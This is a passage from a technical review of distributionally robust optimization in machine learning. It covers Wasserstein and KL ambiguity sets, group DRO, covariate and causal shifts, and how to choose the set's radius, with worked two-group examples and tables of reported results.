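Examples from Kuhn and colleagues show that the norm penalty can overstate the worst-case increase in risk when the data are restricted to a range. The only training point is 0, and the loss is max(0, x − 1), which has Lipschitz constant 1. If x can be any number, the adversary can move a fraction 1/k of the mass to kε, and the risk approaches ε as k grows. If x can't exceed 2, the adversary does best by moving a fraction ε/2 to 2, which gives a risk of ε/2. The norm penalty is still ε, twice the true increase. The same problem arises with data that have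 natural limits, such as pixel values.

Squared error is not Lipschitz, and its worst-case risk over a type-1 ball can be infinite. In the two-group example, moving a fraction 1/k of the population from 0 to 0.2k gives an average distance moved of 0.2 for any k, but it adds roughly 0.04k to the risk. A type-2 ball rules this out by limiting the average squared distance.

Other losses allow exact solutions without a penalty formula. If the loss is the maximum of finitely many functions that are concave in the data, and the possible data form a closed convex set, the worst-case risk around a sample can be found by solving a finite convex problem. For quadratic losses and a type-2 ball with straight-line distance, it can be found by solving a semidefinite program, a type of convex problem with standard solvers. Training the model at the same time also requires the loss to be convex in the model's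 parameters, which generally rules out neural networks.

### Neural networks and adversarial training

Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, made the approach practical for neural networks by fixing the price λ instead of the radius. The learner minimises E_P[ℓ_λ(z)], which removes the outer search over λ. Training repeats three steps:

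1. Take a training example z and search for the z′ that maximises ℓ(z′) − λ‖z′ − z‖².
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at z′ with respect to the model's parameters.
3. Move the parameters in the opposite direction.

The first step is easy if the loss is smooth and λ is high enough. Suppose the gradient of the loss with respect to the data changes by at most L per unit of distance. When λ is above L/2, the transport penalty curves the objective downwards more strongly than the loss can curve it upwards, so the objective has a single peak and gradient ascent finds it. In the two-group example L is 2, which gives the earlier condition λ > 1. A high λ also keeps the moves short, so Sinha and colleagues claim only moderate robustness, with little extra computation or loss of statistical performance compared with ERM.

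Fixing λ still gives a guarantee, because the dual bound holds for every λ and every radius. With λ = 2, the penalised value at t = 0.1 is 0.18, so the risk is at most 2ε² + 0.18 throughout the ball of radius ε. At ε = 0.3 this bound is 0.36, which equals the worst-case risk. At ε = 0.447 it is 0.58, slightly above the worst-case risk of 0.558.

Standard adversarial training trains a classifier on inputs altered to mislead it, and it limits each example separately. Birrell and Shen express it as a transport cost that is zero for moves of up to δ and infinite for longer moves or changes of label. The objective is then

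E_P[ max over ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ δ of ℓ(x′, y) ]

They also consider soft versions, which impose a finite penalty for moving an example more than δ, so an example can move farther if an especially damaging input lies nearby. They cite experiments in which soft versions made classifiers more robust.

A limit on each example gives a very different set from a limit on the average. Suppose each outcome in the two-group example can move by at most 0.447. The worst-case risk is

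0.9(|t| + 0.447)² + 0.1(|1 − t| + 0.447)²

and its minimum is at t = 0. Because every outcome moves by the same amount, the rise in risk depends on the mean absolute error, which is lowest at the median. At share 0.3 this prediction has a risk of 0.3, compared with 0.25 for ERM. The set does not contain that test distribution, since reaching it takes a move of 1 for a fifth of the population. Training against small changes to every example offers no protection here against large changes to a few.

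### What should a move cost?

The dual remains valid for any non-negative transport cost that is zero only when nothing moves and that meets a technical continuity condition. A trainer can therefore assign low transport costs to moves in directions where the data are likely to change and high costs to other moves. The trainer can also use knowledge of groups or causes to restrict the moves further.

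A data point can also move by changing its label, and Kuhn and colleagues write κ for the distance that this change adds. The norm penalty for logistic regression assumes that κ is infinite. With a finite κ, the adversary can change at most a fraction ε/κ of the labels. Under the logistic loss, flipping the label of a correctly classified example raises its loss by the size of its score, so the adversary flips the labels of the examples that the model classifies correctly with the most confidence. A low κ allows for mislabelled data and for changes in the relation between inputs and labels, including labels that an input never had in training.

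Transport sets take into account how far data points move, so they avoid Hu and colleagues' objection that f-divergence DRO for classification ranks classifiers in the same order as their training error. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn note that the worst case over a KL ball depends only on how the losses are distributed, whereas over a Wasserstein ball it also depends on where the data points are. Suppose two classifiers label every training example correctly, but every example is 0.1 from the first one's decision boundary and 1 from the second's. Reweighting the examples cannot create a mistake, so both classifiers have a worst-case error of zero in every f-divergence ball. In a type-1 Wasserstein ball of radius 0.02 with fixed labels, the adversary can push 20% of the examples across the first boundary but only 2% across the second.

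### Moving and reweighting together

Birrell and Shen study sets in which the adversary can do both. To get from P to Q, it first reweights P into an intermediate distribution η, then moves the mass of η to Q, and it divides the budget between the two steps in the cheapest way:

D(Q‖P) = min over η of { f-divergence of η from P + transport cost from η to Q }

If the f-divergence is KL, the worst-case risk over all Q with D(Q‖P) ≤ r is

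min over λ > 0 of { λr + λ log E_P[exp(ℓ_λ(z)/λ)] }

This is the KL dual with the original loss replaced by ℓ_λ, the loss after moving. Training moves each example to a position that raises its loss, then gives the most weight to the examples with the highest ℓ_λ.

In the two-group example with squared transport cost, the smallest radius that admits share 0.3 is 0.141. A distribution reaches this share at that radius by raising group B's weight from 10% to 23% and moving the remaining 7% of the mass from 0 to 1. Even with outcomes unrestricted, DRO now predicts about 0.17 instead of 0.1, because the worst case contains more of B as well as more extreme outcomes.

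| Ambiguity set | Prediction | Worst-case risk | Risk at share 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type-2 radius 0.447, outcomes any number | 0.1 | 0.558 | 0.25 |
| Type-2 radius 0.447, outcomes 0 or 1 | 0.3 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Each outcome moves by at most 0.447 (share 0.3 is outside this set) | 0 | 0.389 | 0.30 |
| KL reweighting and squared transport, radius 0.141, outcomes any number | 0.17 | 0.52 | 0.23 |

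The combined set improves the prediction, but its guarantee is still more than twice the actual risk. Knowing the range of the outcomes helps much more here than adding reweighting.

Birrell and Shen cite experiments in which the combination made several existing adversarial training methods more robust. For classification, they also extended their finite-sample guarantee for transport sets to the combined sets.

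### Worst cases from generative models

A Wasserstein ball includes every distribution that can be reached by moving the training data points a small enough distance on average, even if the resulting data points look implausible. One remedy is to restrict the adversary to distributions that a generative model can produce. Wen and Yang (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Diffusion Ambiguity Modeling*, use diffusion models, which learn to generate data by reversing a process that gradually adds noise to training examples. A score-matching loss measures how well a model has learned this reversal. The ambiguity set contains every distribution generated by a diffusion model whose score-matching loss on the training data is at most ε.

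A low score-matching loss bounds KL(P‖Q), up to some approximation terms. The usual KL ball bounds the reverse divergence, KL(Q‖P). KL(P‖Q) is finite only if Q covers everything that P produces, but Q can also produce examples that P never does.

That limit alone does not keep the new examples realistic. If Q puts 10% of its mass on new examples and otherwise matches P, then KL(P‖Q) is −log 0.9 ≈ 0.105, however far the new examples are from the old ones. The diffusion model has to make them realistic. Wen and Yang expect it to because such models represent data well, but they don't prove that it does.

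The method looks for the worst case by adjusting the diffusion model with reinforcement learning so that it generates examples with high loss. A penalty on the score-matching loss rises whenever that loss exceeds ε and falls otherwise. The method then trains the predictor on the generated examples and repeats both steps. With enough iterations and samples, it comes close to a stationary point, but it is not guaranteed to reach the lowest possible worst-case risk.

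Wen and Yang tested the method on renewable-energy prediction, using data from regions and years with shifted distributions.

| Method | Average of the mean squared errors | Highest mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.0450 | 0.0946 |
| Wasserstein DRO | 0.0342 | 0.0879 |
| KL DRO | 0.0288 | 0.0831 |
| Diffusion-based DRO | 0.0163 | 0.0509 |

Wasserstein DRO did worse than KL DRO on average, although only the Wasserstein ball can contain distributions with new data points. Wen and Yang suggest that the approximations needed to apply Wasserstein DRO to neural networks make it too conservative. The experiment covers only one prediction task, so it is weak evidence about which kind of set works best in general.

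*3D-Learning* (Wen, Fan and Yang, 2026) applies the same kind of set to predicting the workload of servers that run large language models. The loss measures how poor the resulting allocation of computing resources is, since underestimating demand degrades the service while overestimating it only wastes capacity. In the paper's simulations, the method did better than conventional DRO both on average and in the worst case.

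## Sets built from known groups and known kinds of shift

The sets in the last two sections limit the size of a shift but put almost no restriction on its form. A trainer often knows something about the form too. For example, a hospital may expect a different mix of patients with the same diseases, or a new testing policy for the same patients. The trainer can then exclude distributions that cannot occur, and the guarantee still holds as long as Q remains in the set.

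### Mixtures of known groups

Suppose every training example carries a group label g, from 1 to m, and write P_g for the distribution within group g. If only the groups' shares can change, every possible test distribution is a mixture of the P_g with shares q_g that sum to 1. Its risk is Σ q_g R_g(f), where R_g(f) is the model's risk in group g. A weighted average never exceeds its largest term, and it equals that term when all the weight is on that group. Hence

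max over all mixtures Q of R_Q(f) = max over g of R_g(f)

Group DRO minimises the right-hand side, the risk in the worst group. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) studies it for neural networks. The model needs group labels during training but not to make predictions. Sagawa and colleagues define the groups using a misleading pattern they already know about. In one of their image datasets, waterbirds usually appear in front of water and landbirds in front of land, and the four groups are the combinations of bird and background. A model that relies on the background fails on waterbirds on land, which are only 56 of the 4,795 training images.

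In the two-group example, the group risks are t² for A and (1 − t)² for B, so group DRO gives t = 0.5 and a risk of 0.25, as before with an unrestricted share. Limiting B's share to at most 0.3 again lowers the prediction to 0.3 and the guaranteed risk to 0.21. This limit also helps if the shares don't change, because the risk at B's original share of 0.1 falls from 0.25 to 0.13. With more groups and an upper limit on each share, the worst mixture gives the highest-risk group its maximum share, then the next highest, and so on until the shares sum to 1. Hu and colleagues instead limited their category weights with an f-divergence ball.

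These sets exclude any change within a group. If the outcome for members of B changed to 2, a prediction of 0.5 would give a loss of 2.25 on each of them, nine times the guaranteed limit.

### Updating the group weights and the model in turn

To train the model, Sagawa and colleagues keep a weight q_g for each group and repeat three steps:

1. Draw an example from a randomly chosen group g and compute its loss ℓ.
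2. Multiply q_g by exp(η_q ℓ), where η_q is a step size, and rescale the weights to sum to 1.
3. Move the model's parameters against the gradient of ℓ, by a second step size times q_g.

Groups with high losses gain weight, so they count more in the model's next update. A simpler version, which updates both weights at once from the exact group risks, shows this in the two-group example. It starts from ERM's t = 0.1 with B's weight at 0.1, η_q = 1 and a step size of 0.25 for the model. B's weight grows by a factor of e^0.81 ≈ 2.25 and A's by e^0.01 ≈ 1.01, so after rescaling B's weight is 0.198. The weighted gradient is 2(t − 0.198) ≈ −0.2, which moves t to 0.149. The next two rounds move t to 0.241 and then 0.348. B gains weight until t passes 0.5, so t overshoots to 0.54 before settling at 0.5 with equal weights.

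An earlier algorithm put all the weight on the worst group at each step, which Sagawa and colleagues found unstable in some settings. For convex losses they proved that, with their gradual updates, the average of the parameters over T steps has an expected worst-group risk within

2m √(10(B_Θ² B_∇² + B_ℓ² log m) / T)

of the optimum, where B_Θ, B_∇ and B_ℓ are upper limits on the size of the parameters, the slope of the loss and the loss itself. In the two-group example with t between 0 and 1, this is about 27/√T. It takes 750 steps to fall below 1, which no risk in the example can exceed anyway, so the bound is useful mainly for its rate. Each pass through the data takes less than 5% longer than in ordinary training.

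Training loss estimates risk less reliably for a small group, so Sagawa and colleagues also add C/√n_g to the loss of a group with n_g examples, where C is a constant the trainer chooses. With 90 members of A, 10 of B and C = 1, the prediction in the example moves from 0.5 to 0.61, towards the smaller group. Large networks that can fit every training example also need strong regularisation, because without it their training loss is close to zero in every group.

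### When DRO amounts to one set of weights

Group DRO ended with equal weights in the example, and importance weighting for a share of 0.5 would have given the same prediction. *On Distributionally Robust Optimization and Data Rebalancing* (Słowik and Bottou, 2022) generalizes this to any finite family of distributions with differentiable risks. At every local minimum of the DRO problem, the risk under some mixture of the distributions has zero gradient. If no mixture of the gradients were zero, some direction would lower every risk, and a small step in that direction would lower the largest risk. Słowik and Bottou extended the result to infinite families under further conditions, which are easiest to meet when the examples lie in a bounded region.

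If the loss is convex, a point with zero gradient is a minimum, so the DRO solution also minimises one reweighted risk. This can fail for non-convex losses. Słowik and Bottou consider two groups with risks tanh(1 + w) and tanh(1 − w), apart from a tiny term that keeps w finite. The larger risk is lowest at w = 0, where both are 0.76. Their average also has zero gradient there, but is at a maximum. Minimising the average pushes w far to one side, where one risk is close to −1 and the other close to 1. Sagawa and colleagues give an example with two data points in which DRO has a worst loss of 0.6, while minimising the weighted average gives a worst loss of 1.0 for every weighting. Słowik and Bottou suspect that such failures are rarer in very large networks, but they say this needs more evidence.

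Even when the right weights exist, they depend on the solution, so a trainer generally has to solve the DRO problem to find them. A common shortcut is to give every group the same total weight, which happens to be right in the two-group example. But if someone splits B into two groups of 5% each, equal weighting gives each of the three groups a third of the weight. The prediction becomes 0.67, and the worst-group risk rises from 0.25 to 0.44. Group DRO still predicts 0.5, because the split doesn't change the possible mixtures of outcomes.

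Group DRO also involves a judgement about which risks are acceptable. Słowik and Bottou trained a linear classifier on a majority and a minority whose best boundaries differ. ERM classified 97% of the majority and 58% of the minority correctly, and DRO 83% and 82%. To control this trade, the trainer can subtract a calibration constant r_g from each group's risk:

min over f of max over g of [ R_g(f) − r_g ]

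In the two-group example, the solution is t = (1 + r_A − r_B)/2, so suitable constants can produce any prediction from 0 to 1. For instance, r_A = 0.09 and r_B = 0.49 give t = 0.3, and the group risks at t = 0.3 are also 0.09 and 0.49. More generally, Słowik and Bottou proved that any local minimum of a weighted risk is also a local minimum of the calibrated DRO problem whose constants are the group risks at that point.

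One recommended approach is to train a separate model for each group first. If the best result for some group is unacceptable, the trainer should improve the data or the model before using DRO. Otherwise, the trainer uses each group's lowest achievable risk as its calibration constant, which turns the problem into minimax regret over the groups. This calibration matters when, for instance, one group's photographs come from bad cameras, so its risk is high under every model.

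### Uncertainty within groups

Group DRO treats each group's distribution as known. This is doubtful when a group has few examples or its members change over time. Konti, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty*, put a Wasserstein ball around the sample from each group and allow all mixtures of the distributions in these balls. The objective becomes

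min over f of max over g of [ highest risk of f in the ball around group g ]

With type-2 balls and unrestricted outcomes, the two terms in the two-group example are (t + ε_A)² and (1 − t + ε_B)². If both radii are 0.1, the DRO prediction stays at 0.5, but the guaranteed risk rises from 0.25 to 0.36. If the trainer is less sure about the smaller group and sets ε_B = 0.3, the prediction moves to 0.6 and the guaranteed risk rises to 0.49.

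Like Sinha and colleagues, Konti and colleagues fix a penalty for moving data and train on the moved examples. In each round, they also use the losses on these examples to update the group weights before updating the model.

They tested this on Adult, a collection of census records used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The six groups were the combinations of three race categories and the two income labels, and the two smallest had about 500 people each. The training data had equal numbers of people at each level of education, while the test data kept the original proportions. The table gives averages over ten runs of a small neural network.

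| Method | Mean accuracy over the six groups | Accuracy in the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 54.7% | 8.2% |
| Wasserstein DRO without groups | 51.7% | 2.9% |
| Group DRO | 69.5% | 56.1% |
| Group DRO with a ball around each group | 71.5% | 61.3% |

A model that always predicted a low income would score 50% on average and 0% in the worst group, so the first two methods had learned little about high earners. Most of the improvement comes from using the groups. Adding the balls raises worst-group accuracy by another 5 points, but the spreads of the two results, ±3.9 and ±6.1 points, overlap. Konti and colleagues also chose the best of several penalties for their method, while group DRO has no such penalty to tune. The choice seems to have mattered little, since worst-group accuracy stayed above 58% at every penalty they tried.

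A second test varied the share of people above a given education level from 10% to 90%. Worst-group accuracy was about 40–45% for group DRO and 60–63% with the balls. This is stronger evidence for modelling changes within groups, but it comes from the same data set and again uses the best parameter setting.

### Only the inputs shift

A trainer who cannot name the groups may still know that the relation between inputs and labels will stay the same. Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures*, assume that the test inputs come from an unknown subpopulation that makes up at least a share α of the training inputs. This is the earlier cap on the density ratio, with c = 1/α, except that the ratio may depend only on the inputs. Write r_f(x) for the model's average loss at input x. The worst-case risk is

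min over η of { η + (1/α) E_P[(r_f(x) − η)₊] }

The formula for the ordinary cap uses each example's loss instead of r_f(x). The adversary can then select examples whose labels are far from the prediction because of noise, although no shift in the inputs could select them.

Duchi and colleagues illustrate the difference with a regression in which 15% of the inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0 and the rest between 0 and 1. The label is |x|, plus normal noise of variance 1 when x is positive. The model is a line through the origin, and the loss is the absolute error. A slope of 1 fits the majority best, and a flatter line compromises between the two sides. For α = 0.15, the formulas give the following values.

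| | Slope 1 | Slope 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean error, minority | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Mean error, majority | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Worst-case risk when only inputs shift | 1.16 | 1.01 |
| Worst-case risk under the ordinary cap | 1.89 | 1.89 |

Under the ordinary cap, the worst 15% of examples for slope 1 are mostly noisy ones from the majority. The two lines therefore perform almost equally under the cap, but the flatter one does clearly better under the set of input shifts.

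The assumption can also exclude the true test distribution. In the two-group example, everyone has the same inputs, so the set contains only P, and DRO predicts 0.1, as ERM does. Duchi and colleagues extend the method to allow for unmeasured variables such as the group. The extension gives an upper bound on the risk, which is looser the more these variables affect the loss.

The average loss at each input is also hard to estimate. With m labels for each of n inputs, for instance from several annotators, the error in the worst-case risk is of order 1/(α√min(m, n)). Most data sets have only one label per input, and for these Duchi and colleagues assume that r_f(x) changes smoothly with x. Their method minimises an upper bound on the worst-case risk, in effect sharing losses among neighbouring examples before looking for the worst ones. With ten input variables, the best rate they prove for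 its error is n^(−1/11), so halving the error takes about 2,000 times as much data. But they observed low worst-case losses even with many input variables, and suspect that the rate is pessimistic.

### Only the labels given the inputs are uncertain

The opposite case arises when a trainer has unlabelled test inputs and labelled data from several sources. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of Conditional Group Distributionally Robust Optimization with Cross-Entropy Loss*, fix the input distribution at that of the test inputs. They assume that the labels given the inputs follow a mixture of the sources' relations, with the same unknown shares γ_l at every input. The objective is

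min over f of max over γ of Σ γ_l · (risk of f on the test inputs with labels from source l)

Consider two hospitals, and suppose that half of the test patients are old.

| | Hospital 1 | Hospital 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of patients who are old | 10% | 90% |
| Ill among the young | 10% | 20% |
| Ill among the old | 30% | 40% |

Overall, 12% of patients are ill at hospital 1 and 38% at hospital 2, so group DRO allows any share from 12% to 38%. When half the patients are old, the two hospitals' illness rates by age imply overall shares of 20% and 30%. Under squared error, a model that predicts one number for everyone predicts 0.38 with group DRO and guarantees a risk of at most 0.236. With the conditional set, it predicts 0.30 and guarantees a risk of at most 0.21.

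The conditional set can contain distributions that are outside the group DRO set. For example, if 15% of the young and 35% of the old test patients are ill, halfway between the rates at the two hospitals, the test distribution is in the conditional set. It is not in the group DRO set, because the only mixture of the two hospitals' full distributions with half the patients old has illness rates of 11% for the young and 39% for the old. The two sets are the same when every source has the same input distribution as the test population.

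Guo and colleagues still need density ratios to estimate each source's term, because the labelled examples come with the sources' inputs. They use a doubly robust correction to reduce the effect of errors in these ratios. In a simulation with two sources, they varied the first source's share of the training data from 10% to 90%, and their method had a lower worst-case risk than group DRO and ERM at every share. Their method minimises worst-case risk, so the simulation mainly shows how much worse the other two methods do on this measure when the assumption is correct.

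No mixture of these hospitals would match a test population in which half the old patients were ill. Kido (2022), in *Distributionally Robust Policy Learning with Wasserstein Distance*, allows for such cases by letting the outcomes given the inputs vary within a Wasserstein ball of fixed radius around a single source. He studies how to choose who should receive a treatment, such as a job programme that another state has tested in a trial. He shows that in special cases the rule learned from the source's outcomes is already robust, for a reason similar to the one behind the earlier result for unrestricted outcomes. If average earnings are $12,000 with the programme and $10,000 without it, a radius of $1,500 lets the adversary lower them to $10,500 and $8,500, and the programme remains the better choice. The robust rule can differ when earnings cannot fall below zero, because the adversary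 then cannot lower the earnings of people who earn little by the full $1,500. Kido found, using data from welfare-to-work experiments in the 1980s, that the robust rule did better in the target population than one that ignored the possible change in outcomes.

### Shifts with a few parameters

Sometimes the trainer knows which mechanism will change. *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (Thams, Oberst and Sontag, 2022) gives the example of a model that predicts disease from a patient's age, whether a doctor ordered a laboratory test, and the test result. Doctors test sick patients more often, so the order itself helps predict disease, and a new testing policy can cause the model to make errors.

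Suppose doctors currently test 80% of sick patients and 20% of healthy ones. The set allows the log-odds of a test, log(p/(1 − p)), to change by δ₁ for sick patients and δ₀ for healthy ones, while everything else stays the same. If neither change may exceed 1, the testing rate can vary from 60% to 92% for sick patients and from 8% to 40% for healthy ones. Each choice of δ gives a known density ratio. With δ₀ = 1, for instance, a tested healthy patient has a weight of 0.405/0.2 ≈ 2.0 and an untested one 0.595/0.8 ≈ 0.74. The worst-case risk of a model f is

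max over allowed δ of E_P[w_δ ℓ]

A limit on the size of subpopulations is harder to translate into a realistic policy. If the test population can be any 20% of the sick patients and any 20% of the healthy ones, it can consist of sick patients who were not tested and healthy patients who were, a shift that Thams and colleagues call implausible. A model that ignores laboratory tests is unaffected by any change in testing policy, but it loses useful information if the policy will change only a little.

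The two-group example fits this framework with one parameter. Raising B's share from 0.1 to 0.3 changes its log-odds by 1.35. Limiting this change to 1.35 in either direction allows shares from 0.03 to 0.3, so DRO predicts 0.3.

Thams and colleagues evaluate an existing model rather than train a new one. Finding the worst δ is a non-convex problem, and large density ratios make the weighted estimate noisy. They therefore approximate the risk by a quadratic function of δ, which they can estimate from the training data without weights. The approximation is intended for small shifts. In an image classification task, it found more damaging shifts than weighting did and gave more reliable estimates of accuracy.

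### Shifts that respect a causal model

A causal model can also restrict how data points move in a Wasserstein ball. *Designing Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization Using Structural Causal Optimal Transport* (Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi, 2025) assumes that each variable is a function of its direct causes plus a noise term, and that the noise terms are independent. In its ambiguity set, the functions stay fixed and only the distributions of the noise terms can change, within a given transport cost.

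Suppose x₂ = 0.1x₁ + u₂, so x₁ has a weak effect on x₂. An ordinary Wasserstein ball can contain distributions in which the two variables are strongly related or in which x₂ affects x₁. Earlier work restricted the ball to distributions that agree with the causal graph, which rules out an effect of x₂ on x₁ but still allows the effect of x₁ on x₂ to grow from 0.1 to 5 if the radius is large enough. Keeping the equation fixed rules out both. If the label is one of the variables, the set also fixes the label's equation, so the label's relation to its causes can change only through the noise.

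The restriction also affects how large a ball centred on a sample must be to contain P. For an ordinary Wasserstein ball in d ≥ 3 dimensions, the required radius generally shrinks only as n^(−1/d), where n is the sample size, so with ten variables, halving the radius takes about 1,000 times as much data. Ehyaei and colleagues show that the rate for their set does not depend on the number of variables, because the noise terms are independent and the trainer can treat each one separately. They also show that the transport distance computed from estimated equations converges to the right one as the sample grows. But if two variables share an unmeasured cause, their noise terms are dependent, and the test distribution can then lie outside the set however large the radius.

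## Choosing the size of the set

The radius of an ambiguity set must cover both sampling error and distribution shift. Sampling error is the chance difference between the training sample and the training distribution P. The test distribution Q differs from P because people use the model in another place or at a later time. More training data reduces the sampling error but not the shift, so the radius needs an allowance for each. If the distance obeys the triangle inequality, the radius can be the sum of the two allowances.

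In the two-group example, outcomes are 0 or 1, so the type-1 Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the difference between their shares of group B. A radius of r around a sample with a share of 0.1 allows shares up to 0.1 + r, and DRO predicts this highest share if it is at most 0.5. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages of bounded quantities, B's share under P exceeds its share in the sample by at most √(log 20 / (2n)) with 95% confidence. The table shows the test risk when B's share is 0.1 in the sample and 0.3 at test.

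| Training examples | Allowance for sampling error | Test risk with this allowance alone | Test risk with another 0.2 for the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.122 | 0.216 | 0.225 |
| 10,000 | 0.012 | 0.245 | 0.210 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.250 | 0.210 |

A trainer who allows only for sampling error does worse as the sample grows. With a small sample, the margin for sampling error is wide and happens to cover part of the shift. More data shrinks the margin, and the prediction returns to 0.1, the value ERM gives.

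### The allowance for sampling error

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn compare a Wasserstein ball around the sample to a goodness-of-fit test. The ball contains the distributions that the test would not reject, and its radius is the test's threshold. The radius needed for the ball to contain P with probability 1 − β grows more slowly than in proportion to log(1/β). Going from 95% to 99.9% confidence raises log(1/β) from 3.0 to 6.9, so the radius grows by a factor of less than 2.3.

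A large number of variables is much more expensive. With d variables, the radius that gives this guarantee is of order

n^(−1/max(2, d))

Ignoring constants, 10,000 examples give a radius of 0.01 with two variables and 0.63 with 20. The radius is larger with 20 variables because n points are sparse in a space with many dimensions, so most of the mass of a continuous P is far from every training example. This makes the transport distance between the sample and P large even when the sample is typical.

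The ball does not have to contain P to bound the risk of one model, and Li and colleagues review several results that use this fact. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues showed that a radius of order 1/√n is enough for structured classes such as linear models. Blanchet and colleagues obtained the same order by requiring only that the ball contain some distribution with the same best parameters as P. Gao removed the dependence on dimension by using a refined measure of the richness of the model class. Most such guarantees need a radius that shrinks to zero as n grows, so Li and colleagues regard DRO with these radii as a remedy for overfitting and not for substantial shifts. They name Azizian and colleagues as an exception, because their bounds allow a fixed radius and do not depend on dimension.

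It is also possible to change the shape of the set. Schuurmans and Patrinos (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization using Cost-Aware Ambiguity Sets*, start from a candidate model and include every distribution under which its expected loss is at most α. If the trainer chose the candidate without looking at the n examples, Hoeffding's inequality gives a valid limit:

α = average loss + (highest loss − lowest loss) × √(log(1/β) / (2n))

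The margin depends on the range of the loss, not on the number of variables. In the two-group example, the candidate t = 0.1 has losses of 0.01 and 0.81. With 100 examples and 95% confidence, α is 0.09 + 0.8 × 0.122 = 0.188, which allows any share from 0 to 0.222. The set has no lower limit on the share because a lower share would only reduce the candidate's loss. A ball has to limit errors in both directions, so the same inequality gives a radius of 0.136 and a highest share of 0.236. The gain is small here because only one direction can be left free, and it can be larger when the data take many values. In their experiments, Schuurmans and Patrinos found solutions that were substantially less conservative than those of existing DRO methods with the same guarantee. They assume that the data take finitely many values and that Q equals P.

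### Why training data cannot reveal the shift

Practitioners usually choose settings such as the radius by cross-validation, which estimates the risk under P. In the two-group example, this risk is 0.09 + (t − 0.1)², so with a large sample, cross-validation selects a radius of zero whatever the test distribution is.

Suppose five trainers have the same training data and make different assumptions about the highest share that B can reach.

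| Assumed highest share | Limit on the risk that DRO reports | Test risk if the share is 0.3 | Test risk if the share stays at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| 0.3 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| 0.4 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

When the true share is 0.3, assumed maximums of 0.2 and 0.4 lead to the same test risk, but 0.2 also produces a false limit of 0.16, while the limit from 0.4 is correct. If the share stays at 0.1, every increase in the assumed maximum raises the risk. The trainer has to choose a row without knowing which of the last two columns applies, and can't learn this from the training data.

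### Evidence from other places and times

Records of earlier shifts are the most direct evidence of how large the set should be. Suppose a trainer knows B's share at nine other hospitals and assumes that the new hospital's share will be no higher than the highest of these. If the new hospital is a random draw from the same population, its share is the highest of the ten with probability 1/10, so the assumption holds 90% of the time. Raising this to 95% would take 19 earlier hospitals. Records from earlier years can be used the same way if future changes are no larger than past ones, which is doubtful after a new law, a new product or an epidemic.

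When past shifts are measured by Wasserstein distance, the distance between the data from two sites includes sampling error as well as the shift. With many variables, this error can put even two samples from the same distribution far apart. A trainer who uses the measured distance as the allowance for the shift will therefore tend to make the set too large.

Limits on group shares can come from knowledge of how the system works, without data from other sites. If members of B can occupy only 30 of a clinic's 100 beds, they make up at most 0.3 of the inpatients when the clinic is full. This assumes that the rule stays in force and that the distribution within each group does not change.

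Trainers with labelled data from several environments can hold some of them out, train with different radii on the rest, and keep the radius that works best on the held-out data. In the two-group example, a trainer who holds out a site where B's share is 0.2 would choose 0.2 as the assumed maximum. With two held-out sites, whose shares are 0.2 and 0.4, a maximum of 0.3 gives the lowest average risk and a maximum of 0.4 gives the lowest worst-site risk. The trainer has to decide which of these risks matters, and assumes that future sites will resemble the held-out ones. Unlabelled test inputs can supply evidence about Q, but only about its inputs.

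### How likely each feature is to change

A trainer may know which features are more stable than others without knowing the size of the overall shift. Sun, Justin and colleagues (2025), in *Mixed-feature Logistic Regression Robust to Distribution Shifts*, use such knowledge to set the transport costs for a Wasserstein ball. Their motivating case is a survey used to predict homelessness, where new wording can change how people answer some questions without changing their housing status.

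For each categorical feature, the trainer states the probability ρ that it will keep its value. If the feature has m possible values, the cost of changing it is

log( ρ(m − 1) / (1 − ρ) )

Changing a yes-or-no answer has a cost of log 9 ≈ 2.2 if the answer stays the same with probability 0.9, and log 99 ≈ 4.6 if it stays the same with probability 0.99. For a numerical feature, the trainer states a range ±u and the probability ρ that the change falls within it, and the cost per unit of change is −log(1 − ρ)/u. If reported age changes by at most 5 years with probability 0.9, the cost of changing it by one year is 0.46.

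These probabilities fix the relative costs but not the size of the set. Sun and colleagues set the radius to −log θ, where the trainer chooses θ between 0 and 1. Changing the less stable answer for 10% of people, the share implied by its stated probability, has an average cost of 0.22, which corresponds to the radius at θ = 0.8. With that radius, the adversary could instead change the more stable answer for 4.8% of people, almost five times the expected 1%. At θ = 0.1, the radius is 2.3 and the adversary can change the less stable answer for everyone.

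The probabilities can come from historical data or from experts, so the method assumes that features will change about as often as they did in the past or as the experts expect. Sun and colleagues also assume that numerical changes are equally likely in both directions and that the shares of the labels stay the same. In the two-group example, their set would contain only P, because the model has no features and the labels cannot change. On public data sets, their method reduced average calibration error by up to 36% and worst-case calibration error by up to 42% compared with an earlier robust method that treats all features alike. They also report that the model still performed well when the stated probabilities were imprecise.

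### Curves of worst-case risk

A trainer who cannot settle on one size can compute the worst-case risk for many sizes. In the two-group example, if B's share can rise to s, ERM's model has a worst-case risk of 0.01 + 0.8s and the prediction 0.3 has a worst-case risk of 0.09 + 0.4s. ERM's is higher once s exceeds 0.2, so to choose between the two, the trainer only has to judge whether the share might exceed 0.2, which is easier than naming its maximum. If the share might exceed 0.3, ERM's model is also unsuitable for someone who cannot accept a risk above 0.25.

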